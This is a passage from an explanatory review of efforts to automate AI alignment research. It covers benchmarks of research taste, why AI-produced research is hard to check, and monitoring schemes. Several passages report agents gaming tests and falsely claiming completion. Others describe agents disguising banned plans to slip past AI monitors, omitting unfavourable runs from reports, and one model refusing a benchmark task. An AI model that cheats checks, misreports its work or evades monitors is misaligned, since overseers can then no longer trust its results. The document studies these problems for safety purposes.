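Some of the gap came from a misunderstanding of the task. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, so it must have been wrong on most of the other 18, in which both addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on same-question pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions had told both people and models not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

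In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people had discussed their judgements while the models had not. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

The experts' initial disagreement is a problem for supervision whatever the models can do. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find its causes. In 17 per cent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. In 23 per cent, researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A team that lets one person choose its projects may be relying on preferences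 that an equally qualified colleague would not share.

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the benchmark cannot show whose taste was better. A model that could foresee which projects would succeed might still score badly if the experts could not. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine learning proposals built from conference submissions, and uses the reviewers' scores for soundness. These scores can help test whether a model notices a flawed method, but a proposal with a sound method can still address an unimportant question.

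### Designing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared models with experts by running the experiments they chose. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the reports. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model, and may not suggest what to try next. Differences in the results should therefore come from the choice of experiments rather than from programming skill.

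The eight tasks cover subjects such as modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models cannot learn the answers, but they published one they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model on. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

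Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking while the processor is idle does not count towards the 40. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Models made six attempts at each task.

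The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the amount of compute the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needs. Two attempts rarely finish with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker one. In their example, the expert uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score of 1. The model passes that score after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, so the compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model had instead finished with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert had passed that score after 10, the multiplier would have been 10/40, or 0.25.

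The compute multiplier depends only on when the model passed the expert, not on the model's final score of 1.5. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares the final scores on a scale where 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the expert's result. In the example, it is 1.5.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
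| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 (0.49–1.14) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

Opus 5.5 therefore needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. Its figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5 and then converted the results. They did this because a direct comparison with the expert does not measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. They are more confident in the trend than in any single model's result.

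The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Opus 5.5 finished only 14 per cent above the best expert. The two measures can differ this much because progress slows late in an attempt, when even a small lead in score may represent many hours of computing.

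The models were also much cheaper. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

These results apply to problems that somebody else has already chosen and made easy to verify. Scoring an answer typically took less than ten minutes and gave nearly the same result each time. In real research, people often have to build their own measure of progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the lower figure is unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. But a drop is what one would expect if models depend heavily on a good measure of progress.

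When the score was hidden, models nearly always built their own test, which is a simple form of formalisation. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

TasteVal gives little evidence about original ideas. A model classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and labelled none as having a newly invented component. The experts did not invent anything either; 72 per cent of their submissions combined published methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified part of one. People may be more original than models, but these tasks did not require originality.

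Agents can show some of this skill without instruction. Wen and colleagues found that when an idea relied on an untested assumption, agents that planned their own work checked it with a quick, small experiment before a full training run, while agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps went straight to the full run.

### Tests on real research decisions

Anthropic tested models on Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It looked for moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course for a while. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

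The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion at 64 per cent of the 129 moments in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the models have probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and at such moments even a mediocre adviser would often suggest something better. The 64 per cent therefore does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On the comparison set of 127 strong human moves, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

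Anthropic added this set to check whether the judge was biased towards AI. The result shows that the judge does not favour the model nearly every time, though it could still have a milder bias. This time the selection disadvantages the models, so neither percentage shows how they would do at a typical moment. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of the model's, because nobody had tried it.

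A test on alignment papers found less progress. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) gave seven models only the headline finding and the experiment behind it from each of four recent papers, and asked them to predict the rest. Each model could make up to 64 proposals at a time. Together, the models predicted all eight experiments behind the hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the more capable Fable 5 on all four papers.

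The lowest-scoring paper was partly a special case, because five of its seven hidden findings concerned a single training technique. The study also acknowledges that a published paper follows only one of many reasonable paths, so a model could get no credit for a good plan. The test is better evidence that some research is hard to predict than that models plan research badly.

### Reading results and knowing when to stop

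The strongest experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress. It still roughly matched the experts, perhaps because the scores had little noise. Rarely repeating experiments would do more harm in research with noisy measurements.

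Part of reading results well is knowing what to expect, and a researcher who can predict an outcome need not run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will not close 90 per cent of the gap until 2030, so this skill is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

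Models also cancel running experiments less often than experts do. Experts cancelled about 11 per cent of the experiments they proposed, Opus 5.5 about 7 per cent and Fable 5.1 about 3 per cent. Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and usually cancelled only because of technical faults.

More thinking may help. In one variation, Opus 5 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to predict results and list the conditions under which it would cancel the experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 per cent, although the margin of error includes no improvement.

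Cancelling one experiment is easier than giving up on a whole approach. Neither agent in the shadow evaluations gave up on its approach when it should have. TasteVal does not test whether a model ends projects at the right time, because the rules require every Researcher to use the full 40 hours. Agents can also give up too early. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.1 dropped the training method that humans used successfully after it got a few bad results.

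### Deciding what a result implies for safety

It is hard to test whether a model draws the right conclusion about safety, because people often do not know the right conclusion. Researchers can test the related skill of judging arguments on questions that experiments cannot settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three such tests.

The main test, which makes up 60 per cent of the index, contains 1,461 arguments against positions in subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Models rate the arguments and are scored on how closely their ratings match those of experts. A second test checks consistency. For example, a model should never give a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. A third test contains multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice.

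Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91 rather than 100, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the team roughly estimated that models would start to reach the limit of the main test in about a year.

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Others independently rated some of them and agreed fairly well, but the score still partly measures agreement with one person. Rating an argument is also easier than working out what dozens of experiments imply. A model that recognises every weak argument it reads about a new chatbot's safety could still miss an objection nobody has written down.

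### Will taste remain scarce?

Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs taste. They argue that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, a varied set of cheap attempts might replace it. An elegant-sounding method, such as estimating the probability that each label is correct, may do worse than simply training a model on its own predictions. Anthropic's summary of their experiment suggests that agents could use "brute force" to find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found, or succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned.

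This argument is convincing when a program can identify the successful attempts. Even then, the attempts have to be varied, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment the agents explored widely only after people gave them different starting directions. Without a reliable score, each additional attempt adds work for whoever judges it.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* adds an objection specific to safety. A company that wants a more capable model can try a thousand ideas and keep those that raise the model's score. But a safety assessment ends in a single decision about a powerful model, which could be catastrophic if wrong. Running a thousand tests for scheming would not help much if nobody could tell which ones measured scheming.

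Africa predicts that good direction will become more valuable as agents make experiments cheaper. Its prediction that people would keep the lead in formalisation and strategic judgement covers the period to about September 2027. The best compute multiplier has risen from well below 1 to 2.3 since Africa was published, but TasteVal does not refute that prediction, because Africa put designing experiments in a separate category and already predicted that AI would improve at it.

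Anthropic thinks research taste might be just another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. It also considers the possibility that larger models and more data will never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Even then, it thinks AI could greatly speed up research, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That account fits work on making models more capable better than it fits work on finding out whether they are safe.

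Much of this dispute depends on whether judgement learned on problems with a score carries over to problems without one. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors expected AI companies to train judgement on scored problems anyway, but was unsure how far it would transfer. The author thought models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-verify benchmark easily improved performance on others.

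Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts at designing experiments in TasteVal but was near chance at choosing between safety proposals. This suggests that the two skills are separate, although the test of proposals was small and the experts disagreed about many of the answers. Opus 5 also had the highest score for judging conceptual arguments, so it does not fail at every task that lacks an automatic score.

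Forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better taste alone would make AI progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes, among other things, that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

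Africa also gives several reasons the prediction could be wrong. Intuition may be a shortcut through possibilities that a machine could search one by one. Strategic judgement may matter less if several independent lines of evidence can establish that a model is safe. Africa thinks the largest change would come from better ways of checking claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions. Agents could then test many definitions of "persona" and discard those whose predictions fail, much as they now discard training methods that don't raise a score.

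## Why is AI-produced alignment research hard to judge?

People still have to decide whether to believe agents' conclusions, however good the agents become at choosing experiments. The original case for automating alignment research assumed this would be manageable because checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### Checking and doing

Leike defended the assumption that work is easier to evaluate than to produce in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Solutions to many mathematical problems take far less time to check than to find. People who could never play professional football can see which team is winning, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one.

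His most relevant example is peer review. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same decision 77 per cent of the time, yet a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Twelve hours of review therefore give a real but not strong signal of a paper's quality. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since reviewers who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other.

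Leike names several exceptions to the idea that work is easier to check than to produce. Shoppers cannot judge food supplements without laboratory equipment, so the market fills up with poor ones. Code that a reviewer is afraid to run may be harder to check than to rewrite. Deliberately hidden flaws are even harder to catch. For example, a malicious programmer can plant a secret weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will not check them.

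John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) argues that people who lack the expertise to do a job usually cannot judge the result either. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client does not understand that this is impossible, so she would probably prefer an expert who agreed to do it.

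Wentworth expects people who hand alignment over to AI to be in the client's position. In his example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and finds no deception, only a prediction of the text that would normally follow such a question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good, so they have no reason to try again.

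A reviewer replies below the essay that understanding an idea is still easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else, a point Leike also makes. Wentworth accepts that partial expertise helps, and he mainly advises people to acquire more of it.

The remaining disagreement is about what the experts need to know. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects alignment researchers to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because "it's our domain of expertise after all". They would only have to judge research at their own level. Wentworth thinks these researchers need expertise in aligning AI much smarter than people, and nobody has had such an AI to practise on.

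### Judging the output and judging the process

Reviewers rarely rely on a paper's contents alone. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it.

Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few suspects could invent such a story. If the suspect were far cleverer than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

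A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think that the colleague was trying to find the right answer. She has less reason to think this of an agent, especially after the misleading reports in Epoch AI's test, so she has to examine the output more closely or investigate how the agent produced it.

People can study how an agent's behaviour changes as problems get harder. For example, if they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an agent on level one, test it on level two and use the result to estimate how it would do on level three. They can also examine the agent's reasoning or internal activity for signs of deception. Either kind of evidence could justify some trust in work that nobody can fully check, but both require people to predict how the agent will behave in a new situation.

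AI-produced alignment research is easiest to judge when the aim is to raise a score, harder in ordinary science and hardest in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. These categories depend on how people can check a claim. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

One alignment project can include all three. The sycophancy researcher can see whether her model's score rose and rerun the experiment to check whether the gain was luck. But she has no experiment that can settle what the gain implies about a much more capable model. A better-qualified reviewer may not be able to settle it either, because experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

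Companies that automate research on AI capabilities will also have to evaluate work that has no clear score. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because these companies have strong commercial reasons to find solutions. But a mistake in capabilities research usually means a failed training run, after which the company can try again. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that people can ultimately measure capabilities by results such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty.

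### How errors survive review without deceit

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no agent intends it to. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests. Judging what such a test implies about behaviour outside it is hard to supervise.

Developers train agents on some tasks by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of. This teaches the agents what reviewers find convincing, including mistakes the reviewers don't notice. People with the same blind spots then miss those mistakes when they check the agents' research.

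Suppose reviewers tend to read too much into honesty tests. They give higher ratings to reports that treat a good test score as strong evidence of general honesty, and training on those ratings makes agents write more such reports. This can happen even if every number in the reports is correct and the agents aren't hiding anything.

A convincing but mistaken safety assessment could be worse than finding no way to align the next model, because a team that doesn't know it has failed may release the model.

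Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures are good evidence that people should not take agents' reports on trust, but weaker evidence that errors go undetected, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could easily tell when a model had cheated or lied. An agent that deliberately sabotaged research would be harder to catch, because it could put its errors where reviewers were least likely to look.

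### How often reviewers find errors

Reviewers miss many errors in research written by people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters inserted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that reviewers in other studies found between a quarter and a third of inserted errors. The rate must depend heavily on how obvious the errors are, but none of these results suggests that ordinary peer review catches most errors.

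Published papers also contain errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Just over half were in mathematics or formulas. Others, such as incorrect cross-references, would rarely affect a paper's conclusions, so the count does not show how many papers had important errors.

Flaws in AI-produced research can be hard to detect from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of two AI research systems. Audits of the paper alone were correct 53.7 per cent of the time on a balanced set of cases, little better than guessing. With records of how the system had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, but nearly one verdict in five was still wrong.

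Some errors are impossible to find from the paper alone. In a study by Beel and colleagues, also reported there, five of 12 experiments by an AI system failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. An invented number can look reasonable until somebody compares it with the log. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes such comparisons for papers written by another AI system. The system's developers, who made the comparisons, found misread results and wrong descriptions of methods, but no references to nonexistent papers.

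Omissions may be harder to notice than false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The study did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything could have scored well.

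Human reviewers might do better or worse on the same papers, but they would have the same trouble spotting omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In Epoch AI's test, for example, an agent left repeated runs out of its report.

Expertise seems to help, as it did in the two shadow evaluations. But the papers in those evaluations had large faults, so the reviewers' success is weak evidence that experts would find a subtle error in a good paper. The reviewers had also spent months on their questions before an agent answered them, which few supervisors will have done.

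None of these experiments planted errors in alignment research and counted how many alignment researchers found them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would search for them with AI assistance. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human judgement in AI training and oversight as "strikingly under-examined" and list limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

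Until somebody runs such an experiment, results from other fields are a rough guide. Much alignment research consists of machine learning experiments, so reviewers probably miss bugs and poor methods about as often as they do in other machine learning papers. The results are a weaker guide to how often reviewers accept a wrong conclusion about safety. Experimenters can easily plant a wrong number because they know the right one, but nobody knows the correct answer to many questions about future models.

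### Trusting AI output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. It matters here because a supervisor usually reads an agent's account of an experiment before looking at the data, if she looks at all.

Many of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources. But doctors working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone, as they would have been if they had reliably kept its correct answers and fixed its mistakes. In another study, explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A research report also explains at length why a conclusion is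 correct, so it might have a similar effect.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts notice an AI system's mistakes. The experts checked the system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors, so they missed almost half of even the largest errors.

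However, the same experts rarely changed their own ratings, so the AI's mistakes seldom misled them. Having their own opinions to compare with the AI's may have protected them, but a supervisor reading about an experiment for the first time has no such opinion.

Reviewers may also consult AI without telling anyone. At ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser rule reported at least one forbidden use.

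The choice of rule barely affected acceptance rates, which were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, but the rule-breaking made the two groups more alike, and the experiment did not test whether reviewers found errors. For supervisors, the survey is more informative than the acceptance rates. A company that asks three people to review an agent's paper may get three opinions influenced by the same model, possibly the one that wrote the paper.

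### Are AI errors harder to find than human errors?

If AI research contained the same undetected errors as human research, automation would not make alignment more dangerous in this respect. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

One reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they miss. Human authors also want approval, but they aren't retrained after every review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports two findings that show how optimisation can defeat a reviewer. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers designed to fool them. Other researchers changed AI reviewers' scores by rewriting a paper's rhetoric without changing its content.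 Both tests used AI reviewers and deliberate manipulation, so they don't show how much ordinary training would help an agent's errors get past an alignment researcher.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, which a person would be unlikely to make and so might not look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test might see. Wen and colleagues' first experiment provides some real examples, because the agents cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. However, most faults that researchers have found in AI-written papers are familiar, such as weak comparisons and overstated conclusions. This is only modest evidence against alien mistakes, because familiar faults are the ones people know how to find.

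Research by copies of one model is also likely to contain the same errors. Human researchers have different training and habits, so one group often notices what another has missed. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that science is trustworthy because of this variety, rather than because individual scientists have excellent judgement. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the AI reviewers together found 22 errors that the best one missed. But those reviewers included models and commercial tools from different developers, and a company that uses only its own model would get less variety.

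The volume of AI-produced research is the best-documented of the five reasons. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic or field and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

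In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 46 per cent of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The rest spent a quarter or less, which may mean that checking was easy for them or that they didn't do much of it.

Finally, agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow. Alignment research shows little sign of this so far, and Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods understandable. A case from mathematics may show what it would be like. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into a computer-checkable form and checking it took another 17 hours. Weeks later, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report.

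A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can know that the proof is valid without understanding the whole argument. They still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one they care about. In alignment, confirming this is often the hardest part, and most claims have no formal proof to check.

### Combining correlated evidence

People can reach the wrong conclusion even if every study they read is correct. An overall safety assessment also depends on how independent the studies behind it are.

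Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be scheming or not. It runs ten studies. A model that is not scheming will pass all ten, while a scheming model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. Each pass therefore favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1.

The model passes all ten studies. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would do this with probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, and the chance that the model is scheming falls from 50 per cent to one in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

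Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model cannot tell when people are testing it. There is a 10 per cent chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model would behave well in every study. The calculation becomes:

P(passes all ten, if scheming) = 0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

P(scheming, given that it passed all ten) = 0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 0.09

The chance of scheming is about 9 per cent, more than 90 times the first estimate. The company would get this wrong even though it had reported every result accurately.

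| Studies that the model passes | Chance that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten that share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% |
| Twenty that share the same assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten that share an assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 1.1% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 1.6% |

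Doubling the number of studies hardly reduces the remaining risk, because almost all of it comes from the assumption they share. Testing that assumption, or running some studies that do not depend on it, would help far more. An agent that can produce another ten studies overnight may therefore add very little evidence if those studies rely on the same assumption.

The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows an example from Bowkis and colleagues, who imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If people don't notice that the papers share this theory, they will be much too confident that the next model is safe.

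In a real assessment, the company would not know that the chance of failure was 10 per cent, and it might not have noticed the assumption at all. Some links between papers would come from the agents' common training, and others from the reviewers' shared biases or the research methods. Three papers can also depend on each other in a way that people would miss if they compared only two at a time.

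The links can also change from one model to the next. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier argument that ruled this out would fail at once. A company could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them. With thousands of papers to choose from, that would probably be another agent.

Human researchers also share assumptions, so a safety assessment written entirely by people could make the same mistake. Automation could make that mistake more likely because the team would have more studies to review, the studies would have more in common, and the team would have less time to look for what they share.

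### Can later research correct the mistakes?

Science has often recovered from errors that nobody noticed at first. Physicists gave up the aether and went on to develop quantum mechanics and general relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test. It has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where they are harder to verify. They argue that alignment cannot depend on later correction, because a company might discover a mistake in its safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous model.

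This objection is strongest for that final decision, but most alignment findings face other tests first. Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful trial on a production model, for example, harmed nobody. Researchers can correct many mistakes this way while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they cannot be sure that a method that works on those models will work on a much more capable one.

*Alignment is not solved* relies on gradual correction. Leike expects automated researchers to improve in many small steps, so that people can update their safeguards along the way. He also suggests asking agents to replicate the most interesting results many times. This should expose lucky scores and some bugs, but replications that share a false assumption will all appear to succeed.

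Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. He also expects current methods to work less well once people no longer understand what models are doing. His optimism therefore depends on building a trustworthy automated researcher before then.

Checking research can be much easier for a person than doing it and still be too slow to keep up with agents. This is why people's experiences with research agents seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues found checking quick compared with the time a person would take to do the research, while Gusev and Bernal Neira could not check work as fast as their agents produced it.

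A quick check may also be inaccurate. Wen and colleagues had a score for each method and could test the method on new datasets. Someone who reads an argument that a future model will have no hidden goals may finish just as quickly, but she has no comparable way to test whether her judgment was correct.

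## What could let one person supervise more research?

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them, so the researchers made the agents describe each method in a fixed format and had AI monitors read the descriptions and the code. Other researchers have tried to save supervisors' time with machine-checked proofs, debates between AI systems and better displays of what agents are doing. There is little direct evidence of how many more alignment results one person could reliably check with any of these approaches, but some evidence of which parts of the job each can take over.

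### Records written before the results

In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent wrote a "mini-paper" without results before training a model. It explained the idea, related research, the training objective, how the agent had built its data, and the settings it would use. The system froze this text and reused it word for word after the model was scored, so the agent could not invent a new rationale to fit the result. Scientists do something similar when they register a study's plan before collecting data.

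An AI monitor compared each mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Any later change to the code required new approval, and the scoring program scored only approved methods.

A supervisor can then read a short description instead of the code, with some assurance that the two match. This assurance matters because 31 per cent of Claude Code's papers in Zhang and colleagues' study did not match their files. The comparison would probably also have caught the substitution in Trehan and Chopra's project, where the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one.

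A frozen explanation can still be wrong. An agent might predict that its data will teach a model to resist pressure from users, but the model's score might rise because it has learned to disagree with everyone instead. Reading all 1,601 mini-papers at 15 minutes each would take one person about ten working weeks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people who read mini-papers find more errors or work faster.

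The format suits training methods because an agent can describe the whole plan in advance. In exploratory research, the plan changes with each result, so the agent would have to write a new record each time. Even brief records could show a supervisor that an agent keeps abandoning approaches, as the alarm agent did in the shadow evaluations.

### Automated review

Chen and colleagues also used AI monitors to look for cheating. Before each run, a monitor read the code for three banned shortcuts: copying answers from the agent or another leading model, using any test data, and generating data with a larger model. After the run, another monitor searched the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every record the monitor had flagged, and confirmed 39 cases.

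In 26 of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test's format. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the first monitor. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could defend copying a test's format as "a generic pressure pattern". The later monitor could read that sentence, but an agent that left such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

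A supervisor who trusts these monitors has 39 records to look at instead of 1,601, but nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Some of the world's best engineers had written that code, according to Anthropic, and the bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would be a substantial improvement. Anthropic did not say how many false alarms its engineers would have had to review. It could run this test only because the bugs had eventually caused visible trouble, and no alignment team has a comparable list of its own wrong conclusions about safety.

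AI reviewers seem especially useful for comparing a paper with its code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the code, and one thought the human reviewers were better at everything else. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed feedback on a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference. People valued the AI reviews for being thorough and for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained of nitpicking, misreadings and a shallow understanding of the field.

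The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations raised the decisive criticisms but listed them among many minor ones, so a supervisor still has to decide which objections matter.

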